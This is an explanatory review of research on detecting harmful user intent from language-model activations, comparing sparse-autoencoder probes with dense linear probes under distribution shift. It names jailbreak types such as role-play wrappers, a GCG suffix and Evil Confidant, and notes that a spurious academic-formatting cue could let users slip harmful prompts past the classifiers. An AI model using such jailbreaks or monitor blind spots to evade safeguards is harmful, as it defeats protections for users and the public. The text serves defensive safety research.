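# Detecting harmful user intent under distribution shift with sparse autoencoder features

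## How activations can reveal harmful intent, and why sparse features were expected to help

Detecting harmful intent means recognizing that a person writing to a large language model wants help with something harmful. A company that runs a model can look for this intent in the prompt, in the answer, or in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Reading activations takes little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway and the detector can be a very small classifier. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) puts the added delay at about 4 milliseconds.

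Such a classifier is trained on example prompts. The prompts it later receives come from other people, in other styles, and sometimes use tricks that did not exist when researchers collected the examples. Detectors tend to fail under this mismatch, which is known as distribution shift. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tested a proposed remedy in which a second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a combination of a few interpretable units. The classifier then uses a handful of those units instead of the raw activations.

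### What the detector has to recognize

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of sparse autoencoder features on unseen jailbreaks. They counted a prompt as harmful if its user asks the model to do something harmful or to enable harm. A prompt about a dangerous topic is therefore not necessarily harmful, and the label does not depend on whether the model complies.

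That last point matters because of jailbreaks, which are changes to a harmful prompt meant to make the model comply with it. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, sort them into wrappers, which embed the original request in a template, and rewrites, which paraphrase it, often with the help of another language model. A few cases show how label, wording and response come apart:

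| Prompt | Dangerous wording | What the model may do | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for bomb-making instructions | Yes | Refuse | Harmful |
| The same request inside a role-play story | Yes, or disguised | Comply | Harmful |
| A request to count the words in a text, where the text is the bomb request | Yes | Count, or refuse by mistake | Harmless |
| A question about how to kill the lights in a room | On the surface | Answer, or refuse by mistake | Harmless |

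A detector that looks for signs of refusal misses the jailbroken request, because a successful jailbreak removes them. If the detector instead reacts to dangerous vocabulary, it wrongly flags the word-counting request, which still contains every dangerous word. Smith and colleagues deliberately included both types of request in their data, as "hard positives" and "hard negatives" respectively.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent a prompt's harmfulness separately from their decision to refuse it. If they didn't, a jailbreak that prevented refusal would also erase the signal a detector needs. The paper compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting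 that closes the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful prompts that the model went on to accept were mostly closer to those for refused harmful prompts than to those for harmless prompts. At the end of the whole input, activations were grouped by whether the model refused.

They also appended a question to harmless prompts, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and then changed the models' activations. Pushing the activations along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts tended to make the models answer yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no. They found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, though future jailbreaks may not do the same.

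### Activations and the linear probe

A language model represents each token as a long vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. For the token at position t and layer l, Zhao and colleagues write the update as

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a prompt can hold information about the whole prompt. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) term transforms each token's vector separately.

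A linear probe is a classifier that reads one such vector h:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each dimension of h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for examples labelled harmful and low for the others. The usual L2 penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small but rarely sets one to zero. The probe therefore uses every dimension, and many papers call it a dense probe.

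The smallest model in Llorente-Saguer's study has 896 dimensions per token, so a probe on it has only 897 parameters. An even simpler method skips the optimization and sets the probe's weight vector w to the average activation vector of the harmful examples minus that of the harmless ones. In his experiments, 100 labelled prompts of each class were enough.

The linear representation hypothesis is the standard explanation for why something as simple as a weighted sum of activations can detect harmful intent. It holds that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. If harmfulness is roughly one such direction, a weighted sum can measure how far a prompt's activations lie along it.

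A good probe score does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. *SafeDepth (2026)* fitted a separate probe at each layer and reports that harmful intent becomes readable at intermediate layers, before the model's final behaviour is fixed. In six combinations of prompt and layer, changing how later layers ran turned a safe refusal into a harmful response. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses (2026)* separately measures how well a probe can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and how strongly the same vector supports a refusal. The gap between readability and use is convenient for a safeguard, because a detector needs only the readable information, regardless of what the model does with it.

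### Sparse autoencoders

The individual dimensions of a residual stream rarely mean anything on their own. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. Each dimension then takes part in a great many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. In the notation of Assogba and colleagues, it has an encoder and a decoder:

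z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder maps the activation vector h, with d dimensions, to a much longer vector z with F entries. Each entry is called a latent (many papers say "feature"). The function σ sets most entries to zero. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. The decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active latent. This sum, ĥ, is the reconstruction.

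Nobody tells the SAE what harm is. It trains on activations from large amounts of text, without labels, and the objective that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used has two parts:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes each active latent in proportion to its value zᵢ and the length of its decoder direction dᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate.

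*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic later applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token. Some responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. Others responded to security flaws in code, or to dangerous and criminal content such as the making of bioweapons. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The other 35 percent or less remains in the error term, which a classifier based only on latents cannot use.

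### From latents to a sparse classifier

An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier as before, with latents in place of raw activations. A k-sparse SAE probe may use only k of them:

p = sigmoid(Σ vᵢ zᵢ + c), with the sum running over the k chosen latents

Researchers were limiting probes to k inputs before they applied the method to SAEs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used it on individual neurons and pointed out that finding the best subset of size k is computationally intractable in general. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents or more, so researchers use shortcuts, two of which are common.

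The quicker method of selecting latents compares class means. It averages each latent's value over the harmful training prompts and over the harmless ones, then keeps the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two averages. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) selected latents this way in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with k at 16 for easy interpretation and 128 for performance, and then fitted a logistic regression on the selected latents. Because the method scores each latent separately, it can select several redundant ones that all fire on the same prompts.

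The alternative is to fit one classifier on all latents with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Unlike an L2 penalty, it pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer nonzero weights. Because all the weights are fitted together, a latent that repeats another tends to drop out. Smith and colleagues varied the penalty strength until roughly k latents remained, then refitted the classifier on those latents without a penalty. This procedure and the ranking by class means gave similar results.

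There is also the matter of where in the prompt to read. A prompt of 50 tokens yields 50 vectors, and the classifier takes one. The simplest option is to read a single fixed token near the end, where attention has had the chance to gather information from everything before it. The other is max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value over all T tokens:

z̃ᵢ = max(zᵢ at token 1, …, zᵢ at token T)

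Max-pooling is easy to interpret for latents. If latent i represents dangerous pathogens, its pooled value is high when pathogens come up anywhere in the prompt. It is harder to justify for raw activations, because a single dimension has no particular meaning and its maximum over a prompt may not have one either. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw dimensions worked poorly across their classification tasks, so using max-pooling for both SAE latents and raw activations can bias a comparison in the SAE's favor.

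Harmful intent may be easier to detect from activations than most concepts. In Llorente-Saguer's tests on four instruction-tuned models, max-pooled raw activations caught 81 percent of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. Reading only the last token of the same bare prompts caught 69 percent, but wrapping the prompts in the models' usual chat format and reading the last token of that caught 91 percent. The model's interpretation of the request seems to collect in the closing tokens of the chat format. He also found that the directions recovered by max-pooling and from the last token were about 73 degrees apart, even with the chat format in both cases, so the harmfulness direction depends a good deal on how one reads the activations.

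### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Most of the experiments report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a detector gives three harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each harmful prompt with each harmless one gives nine pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of them, all except the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, which here is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect ordering gives 1.0, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

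AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but a detector that raises the alarm at 0.5 would catch nothing. Someone who deploys a detector has to choose that threshold, and AUROC doesn't show which one to choose. In the example, a threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three harmful prompts with no false alarms, while 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the three harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged is the false positive rate, which has to be very low in a service where nearly all prompts are harmless.

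Ordinary linear probes are a strong baseline by this measure. *Learning to Stay Safe (2026)* reports AUROC above 0.9 for probes of harmful intent, on both data like the training data and held-out evaluations. Llorente-Saguer reports an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. Some of these were "abliterated" versions, meaning that other people had edited the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse. They scored within 0.003 of the normal versions, which fits the separation of harm from refusal described above.

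The same study shows that a classifier with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts at a low false positive rate. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30 percent of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. All of the prompts were single-turn, cleanly written English without jailbreak wrappers, so we can infer little from these results about performance under attack.

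### Noise, spurious correlation and true signal

A classifier can score well on its training prompts by relying on three kinds of pattern, which Smith and colleagues call noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that appears in the training sample by chance, such as an unusual surname that occurs in four harmful prompts and no harmless ones. A spurious correlation holds across the sources of the training prompts but not elsewhere. True signal predicts harmful intent wherever the prompts come from.

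Full stops provide a real example of a spurious correlation. Researchers often pair AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a set of everyday ones. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt he used ended in a full stop and that hardly any Alpaca prompt did. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. He stripped the punctuation before fitting any probe.

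The usual check in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data for testing and train on the rest. This catches a detector that relies on chance patterns, such as a surname in the training prompts, because those patterns will not predict anything in the test prompts. It does not catch a detector that relies on full stops, because the AdvBench prompts in the test portion also end in full stops. Such a detector would get a nearly perfect score on this test but fail completely on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, because none of the HarmBench prompts in the study ended in a punctuation mark.

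HarmBench would serve here as an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, meaning one drawn from different sources or types of prompt than the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the general argument for such tests with a toy example, in which they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout did not expose the problem, and its accuracy fell to chance only when the positions changed. Both rules fit the training data, so the network could not have learned from that data which one was intended.

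An OOD test exposes a detector's reliance on a cue only if the shift breaks that cue. If the harmful prompts in the new set also ended in full stops, the punctuation detector would pass again. A near-perfect OOD score is therefore evidence about the particular shifts tested, and how strong that evidence is depends on how much the new sources and jailbreaks differ from the old ones.

### The argument for sparse features

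When several rules fit the training data, something other than the data has to settle which one a classifier learns. Machine-learning researchers call the assumptions that do this its inductive bias. The case for SAE probes was that they have a better one. As Smith and colleagues later set out their original reasoning, it comes to roughly this:

1. Harmful intent is a fairly simple function of a small number of concepts.
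2. SAE latents match those concepts, with a single latent or a small cluster for each.
3. A probe limited to a few latents has less room to use spurious cues than a probe that weighs every dimension.
4. So a sparse SAE probe should generalize better to unfamiliar prompts than a dense probe trained on the same examples.

The concepts they had in mind for the simple function included some that make a request harmful, such as danger and violence, and others that only tend to accompany harmful requests, such as typical jailbreak phrasing. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal Anthropic report by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (October 2024), gives an idea of what such a function might look like. It shows a decision tree for detecting bioweapons requests that uses just three latents. One fires on mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens, one on how to turn something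 into an aerosol, and one on how to keep a pathogen viable. A person can read that rule and see why it should also work on a prompt in a new style.

Templeton and colleagues found some evidence that latents match concepts. Their latents often responded to the same idea across languages and in both abstract and concrete mentions. If a latent for bomb-making fires in Korean as well as English, and in role-play as well as direct requests, then a classifier's weight on it remains useful when the language or framing changes. However, they warned against reading too much into the mere existence of latents for dangerous content. A latent that tracks a topic would also fire on a harmless request, such as one to count the words in a passage about bomb-making.

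A probe on a few sparse features was expected to pick up fewer spurious cues because it has less capacity. A dense probe with a thousand or more weights can add up many faint hints, such as length, register, punctuation and use of the imperative, that would each count for little alone, while a probe with ten latents cannot. Gurnee and colleagues had made a similar case for sparse probes on neurons, where low capacity helps by making it harder for the probe to memorize patterns that merely accompany the concept. Sparsity limits the number of cues, but those that remain can still be spurious. On unstripped AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, for example, a latent for final full stops would rank near the top in any ranking by class means.

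The hypothesis predicts that a dense probe will match or beat an SAE probe on familiar prompts, and that the SAE probe will do better once the sources and the jailbreaks change. A dense probe fits the labels directly, while an SAE learns its dictionary without them, so Smith and colleagues expected no advantage for sparse probes on prompts like those in training. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly reasoned that interpretable latents should help most under hard conditions, with few examples, wrong labels or shifted data.

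## October 2024: Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers and the first favourable result

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues found latents for dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for developing biological weapons, but cautioned that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". Five months later, Bricken and colleagues, from the same Anthropic team, tested one possible use by training classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They trained some classifiers on SAE latents and others on raw activations, then compared them on several test sets.

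The researchers published the results as an informal note and asked readers to treat them like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Such classifiers were appealing partly because they might fail in different cases from other protections, such as finetuning, so a company could add them to the protections it already had.

### The experiment

The team worked with two language models, Claude 3 Sonnet and an 18-layer transformer that Anthropic also used in other research. The SAE for Sonnet had about 1 million latents. They read the residual stream at the middle layer of both models. The harmless prompts included ordinary biology questions, such as one about the long-term complications of pneumonia, so a classifier couldn't succeed by flagging every prompt about biology.

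All the training prompts were synthetic (machine-generated). The team had five synthetic test sets, numbered 1 to 5, and one human-written test set. Set 1 followed the same distribution as the training data, and the team used it to choose each classifier's penalty strength. Set 3 contained the prompts of set 2 translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The Sonnet experiment had no set 1, so the team used set 2 to choose the penalty strength.

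Both classifiers were logistic regressions. The one on latents had an L1 penalty, which drops most inputs, and the one on raw activations had an L2 penalty, which keeps them all. These are natural choices, but a gap in the scores could come from the different penalties or the different inputs. A k-sparse probe fixes the number of latents in advance, whereas here the team used validation data to set it. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether latents make good inputs than of whether a few of them are enough.

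| Model | Test prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | Synthetic | Max-pooled latents matched raw activations or did slightly better |
| 18-layer model | Human-written | Reading the last token worked better than max-pooling |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Synthetic | Max-pooled latents did best |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Human-written | Raw activations did slightly better than latents |

### Translated prompts and human-written prompts

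The favourable result came from set 3, the translated and encoded prompts, where the classifier on latents reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the classifier on raw activations reached 0.90. This means that, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the classifier on latents ranked them in the wrong order about 4% of the time, compared with about 10% for the classifier on raw activations. The gap was wider than on set 2, which contains the same prompts in their original form.

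The argument for sparse features predicts this pattern, since a latent for a concept should still activate after translation, while cues in the English wording should be lost. Neither classifier can decode base64, so the language model has to do that in its earlier layers for the activations to contain anything to detect. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, the classifier on raw activations classified the pneumonia question differently in chat shorthand than in full sentences, while the classifier on latents correctly classified it as harmless both times.

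The human-written prompts were also a shift away from the training data, and the SAE had no advantage on them. On Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better. It is hard to say which shift should count for more, but the human-written set looks like the more relevant test for a detector that has to work on real users. Translation changes how a prompt looks but keeps the request and any habits the generator had in composing requests, whereas a human author changes all of these.

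### Chat tags, biology data and max-pooling

The scores depended heavily on how the team prepared the data and read the latents. Bricken and colleagues found that if the language model was trained on conversations with "Human" and "Assistant" tags marking the speakers, the training data for the SAE and the classifier should have those tags too. Otherwise, neither dataset should have them. Adding tags to the classifier's data raised the latents' scores, and consistent tagging also mattered for raw activations.

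The May 2024 SAEs would have failed this requirement, because Templeton and colleagues trained them on text without any tagged conversations. The effect plausibly occurs because a chat model processes bare text differently from a request it is about to answer. Llorente-Saguer later found that the usual chat format greatly improved detection from the last token, which fits this explanation.

The SAE also needed a lot of biology in its training data. In the September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of small research results, several of the same researchers reported that even the SAE with 34 million latents had few specific to bioweapons. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training data. Afterwards, the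 most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to discussions of dispersing viral particles.

In the classifier experiments, this extra biology data improved the latents' scores on every test set except the human-written one. The dictionary behind the 0.96 result was trained on what the team calls a 90 percent bio mix. Both the additional SAE data and the classifier's training prompts were synthetic text about bioweapons, so the dictionary may have adapted to patterns in machine-written text as well as to biology. This would explain why scores on the human-written set did not improve, though the team did not test this explanation.

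Retraining an SAE for a domain also gives up part of its advantage over linear probes. Templeton and colleagues had argued that once an SAE is trained, a team can find the latents for a new concept with one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a linear probe may need a new dataset for each concept. The bioweapons classifier needed both a labelled dataset and an SAE trained for the domain. The alternative is a dictionary large enough to cover every dangerous subject in detail, but Anthropic suggested that covering even one layer completely might take more computation than pre-training a language model does today.

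Max-pooling put the latents ahead of raw activations on every synthetic set. On the human-written set, using only the last token worked better, and Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why. They suggested overfitting, because pooling makes roughly 100 times as many latents active per prompt, which gives the classifier many more ways to fit quirks of the synthetic data. If they are right, pooling weakens the original argument for SAE probes, because an SAE describes one token with few active latents, but the pooled description of a whole prompt is no longer very sparse.

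Later groups found less benefit from pooling. Smith and colleagues found that it helped little in their tests on harmful intent, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results from simple baselines without an SAE when they let probes read several tokens. Bricken and colleagues had already noted that both of their methods discard information, and that attention-based pooling might improve results for both latents and raw activations.

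### What the SAE leaves out

When a classifier on latents does worse than one on raw activations, the likely cause is that the latents lack information in the residual, h − ĥ, the part of the activations missing from the SAE's reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to the residual and used its predicted probability for each prompt as an extra input alongside the latents. This closed the gap in the cases where latents had done worse.

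More surprisingly, the residual alone worked about as well as the latents or the full activations. One would expect leftovers to do worse. The team did not look into it further, but they proposed an explanation based on shrinkage, a known side effect of the sparsity penalty that makes an SAE systematically underestimate the values of active latents. Suppose that a latent with decoder direction d should have the value 10, and the SAE gives it 8. The residual then keeps the other two units:

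h − ĥ = (10 − 8) d + everything else the SAE missed

A linear probe can make up for the smaller scale by giving the direction d five times the weight, as long as the rest of the residual does not obscure the signal. On this explanation, the residual performs well because of an artefact of training, and its performance is not a sign of missing concepts. The residual may also hold information about harm that no latent represents, in which case the dictionary lacks information that a detector needs. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

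Either way, the repair leaves the classifier only partly interpretable, because the extra input is the output of a dense probe, and nobody can read that output concept by concept.

### The academic-formatting latent

To find out what the classifier had learned, Bricken and colleagues looked at the examples on which its most important latents fired. One latent fired on instructions to format a text like an academic publication. It had a large negative weight, so it counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless, even though the format a user asks for has nothing to do with whether the request is harmful.

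They then counted how often the latent fired in each test set. In synthetic sets 1 to 3 it fired on 10 to 15 percent of the prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in the synthetic data. As with the full stops in AdvBench, a random held-out sample could not have exposed the problem.

Next they set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier. Scores fell on sets 1 to 3 but not on sets 4 and 5, and the effect on the human-written set was neutral. The latent helped only on test sets that shared the flaw, so the higher scores on those sets were partly due to the flaw.

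Set 3, the source of the 0.96 result, is one of them. Translation keeps a prompt's formatting request, so a latent that fires on this request in Korean carries the spurious correlation across languages, just as a pathogen latent carries the true signal. Some of the latents' lead over raw activations on set 3 may therefore come from a shortcut that survived translation better in the latents. A version of set 3 with formatting requests balanced between harmful and harmless prompts would have settled this, but the team reports no such test.

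A user could also exploit the link with academic formatting to make harmful prompts appear harmless to either classifier.

Bricken and colleagues saw finding the flaw as an argument for using SAE latents. They considered latents better suited to finding spurious correlations in labelled text than individual neurons, which are less specific, or word counts, which miss abstract patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues later weakened this argument by showing that simple methods without an SAE could find them about as well.

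But the interpretability researcher Sam Marks has argued that removing a spurious correlation is a fairer test of latents than finding one. He thinks there was never a strong reason to expect a probe to generalize better just because it was restricted to a few latents, but he does believe in having a person exclude latents that they know to be irrelevant. His group had done this for a biography classifier that relied on gender, without needing labelled data that isolated gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes it weaker evidence than it first seemed. Removing the academic-formatting latent was a small experiment of the same kind. It made the classifier's reasoning more defensible, but it made no difference on the human-written prompts, where one would hope for a gain.

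### How much the result could support

The best-supported claim is that latents correspond to concepts. Besides the translated prompts, Bricken and colleagues tested decision trees, which classify a prompt by checking one input after another. Trees trained on latents outperformed trees trained on raw activations. This makes sense if individual latents have a meaning that individual raw dimensions lack, but it doesn't count against linear probes, which can combine many dimensions at once. Both kinds of tree did worse than logistic regression, so they would mainly be useful when understanding the detector matters more than getting the best performance.

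The results gave much less support to the idea that sparsity keeps spurious cues out. The sparse classifier gave a large weight to academic formatting, even with an L1 penalty and an SAE trained for the domain. The dense classifier learned the same cue, so sparsity made no difference here.

It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond bioweapons. A bioweapons detector can work fairly well using a few concepts, such as dangerous pathogens and methods of dispersal, and the team knew the subject in advance, so they could add relevant text to the SAE's training data. Harmful intent in general also includes fraud, violence, hacking and much else. A company could add training text for each of these, but not for kinds of misuse it hasn't thought of, which are the cases where it would most want a detector to generalize.

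I think 0.96 against 0.90 justified a larger test on broader data, but not yet a preference for SAE probes in a working safeguard. Bricken and colleagues noted that latents add significant complexity, called raw activations a strong baseline, and said raw activations may be the better choice when performance matters more than the particular benefits of latents.

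## March 2025: Google DeepMind tests detection on unseen jailbreaks

On 26 March 2025, five months after Anthropic's informal note, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a broader test in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a collection of research notes that they didn't consider a good fit for a paper. They looked for harmful intent of any kind, where Anthropic had looked only for bioweapons requests, and tested their probes on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe made almost no mistakes on the unfamiliar prompts. The sparse SAE probes generalized worse than the linear probe, although the team had expected them to generalize better.

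### Choosing a task that could show whether SAEs help

The team had good reason to want SAEs to perform well, because it had put a great deal of work into them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. These SAEs have over 30 million latents in total, and training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The paper ends with a list of open problems, which includes using SAEs to detect or fix jailbreaks better than fair baselines do.

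Judging an SAE is difficult because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. Many latents have an obvious meaning and others don't, and inspecting examples can't settle how good a dictionary is overall. Smith and colleagues decided to test whether SAEs were useful. They wanted a task that had an objective score, that other people already cared about, that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and on which SAEs had a plausible advantage. Detecting harmful intent under distribution shift seemed to fit.

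The Google DeepMind team set a fairly low bar for success. Ideally, SAE probes would have beaten a well-built baseline, but the team would also have been encouraged if the probes had come close while working in a substantially different way.

### Training prompts and unfamiliar prompts

All the experiments used Gemma 2 9B IT, an instruction-tuned chat model with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with everyday ones from Alpaca. The team then made both classes harder to classify by adding jailbreaks to harmful prompts and rewording prompts so that their dangerous text became harmless in context.

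| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, over-refusal prompts, an internal chat training set |
| Jailbreaks | AIM, role-play, GCG suffix, "cocky genius" | Evil Confidant, Pliny's "Google" prompt |
| Harmless rewordings | Count the words; ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

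The validation examples check only for memorized noise, while the OOD examples come from new sources and use new jailbreaks and rewordings.

Over-refusal prompts are harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 of them, all generated automatically. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each into five that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other language models checked each rewrite, and it was kept if most of them judged it safe. The benchmark also has about 600 toxic prompts, so that a model can't score well by answering everything.

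The six jailbreaks add text to a harmful request without changing the request itself. AIM and Evil Confidant, which circulated on a public jailbreak site, tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Members of the team wrote two more role-plays, one about a cocky genius and one about a character in a coming-of-age show who acts out the user's instructions. The GCG suffix is a string of mostly gibberish tokens that an algorithm found by searching for text that makes models comply. Pliny's "Google" prompt came from a public repository of jailbreaks.

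The team had tried a larger number of jailbreaks and measured how well each worked. When it could choose between jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training data to make the OOD test harder. It avoided very long jailbreaks because collecting activations from them was slow.

The harmless rewordings keep the original text, including its dangerous words, but no longer require the model to carry out the request. In the training set, the user asked how many words the text contained, or put the request in a numbered list of innocent instructions and told the model to ignore that item. In the OOD set, the user asked the model to repeat the text in capital letters or to suggest synonyms for its key words.

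Suppose the same HarmBench request appears in two prompts, a harmful one that puts it inside a role-play and a harmless one that puts it inside a word-counting task. A detector that scores only the request's wording gives both prompts the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5 on a set made entirely of such pairs. To do better, it has to pick up what the user is asking for.

A detector could still score well on the training data just by learning that phrases about counting words indicate "harmless". The OOD set was a check on this, since its rewordings contain no request to count anything.

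### Dense probes, sparse probes and reconstructions

Smith and colleagues compared four ways of reading the model's activations:

- a dense linear probe on the raw activations;
- a single SAE latent, chosen because it separates the two classes best;
- k-sparse SAE probes, with k from 2 to 50;
- a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations.

Using a single latent is the most direct test of the original hope. If a dictionary contained a clean latent for harmful intent, reading that latent alone would be enough, and spurious cues could not enter through other inputs. The k-sparse probes allow harmful intent to be a combination of several concepts.

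The probe on the reconstruction has little practical use, since it is no easier to interpret than an ordinary dense probe. Its purpose is diagnostic. A k-sparse probe can fail because a few latents aren't enough, or because the SAE has lost information that no choice of latents would bring back, and this probe isolates the loss of information. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions, so a linear probe with weights w computes

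w·ĥ = Σᵢ (w·dᵢ) zᵢ + constant

Every active latent contributes, each with the weight w·dᵢ, and there is no limit on how many. The same weights applied to the raw activations would give

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

The only difference is the last term, which depends on what the SAE left out. If the best probe on ĥ does worse than the best probe on h, the SAE has discarded or distorted information useful for detection.

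The team also compared where in the input and the model to read. Taking the highest value over each input's whole sequence generally worked best, but reading only the marker that Gemma's chat format places at the end of the user's turn did about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about harm at that marker. This would explain why pooling over the sequence mattered less here than in Anthropic's biology experiments, where the evidence may have been scattered through the prompt. Reading at layer 20, near the middle of the model, gave the most reliable results.

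### Retraining the SAEs on conversations

The team's early results with SAE probes were disappointing, and it wanted to check that its particular SAEs weren't the cause. Gemma Scope includes some SAEs trained on the chat model, at layers 9, 20 and 31, with about 16,000 or 131,000 latents. According to Lieberum and colleagues, these were trained on ordinary pretraining data, mostly in English, rather than real conversations. The team had wrapped each document in Gemma's chat format as if it were a user's message.

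Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence that an SAE's training data matters. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, they trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and number of tokens. One SAE learned from general text in chat format and the other from real conversations. They then used a few latents from each SAE to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A single latent from the conversation SAE gave a more accurate reconstruction than 32 latents from the other SAE.

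The two SAEs also learned different kinds of latents. The strongest refusal-related latent in the conversation SAE fired at the end of harmful requests, while its nearest counterpart in the other SAE often fired on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred. The harmless rewordings in the DeepMind experiment reveal this difference. Kissane and colleagues suggest that general text has many mentions of harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with a limited number of latents is unlikely to learn one for harmful instructions.

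Smith and colleagues tried two remedies, training new SAEs from scratch on chat data alone and fine-tuning the existing ones on conversations that included the model's own replies. Both methods produced better probes than the original SAEs did. The two performed similarly, so the team used fine-tuning, which takes less compute, for its main results.

Several refinements made no clear difference to the probes:

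- starting from an SAE for the base model or from one for the chat model;
- starting from an earlier point in the SAE's training, so that the total number of training steps stayed the same;
- resetting a share of the latents before fine-tuning, in case all of them were already taken up by other concepts;
- adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, in varying amounts.

The last refinement's failure is the most surprising. Anthropic had improved its bioweapons classifiers on most test sets by giving the SAE more biology text, and adding the prompts that the probe learns from seems like the most direct version of that approach. A few thousand prompts may have been too few to change the dictionary much. Smith and colleagues also think that their setup could be too noisy to show small improvements, and that a larger set of prompts might have revealed some.

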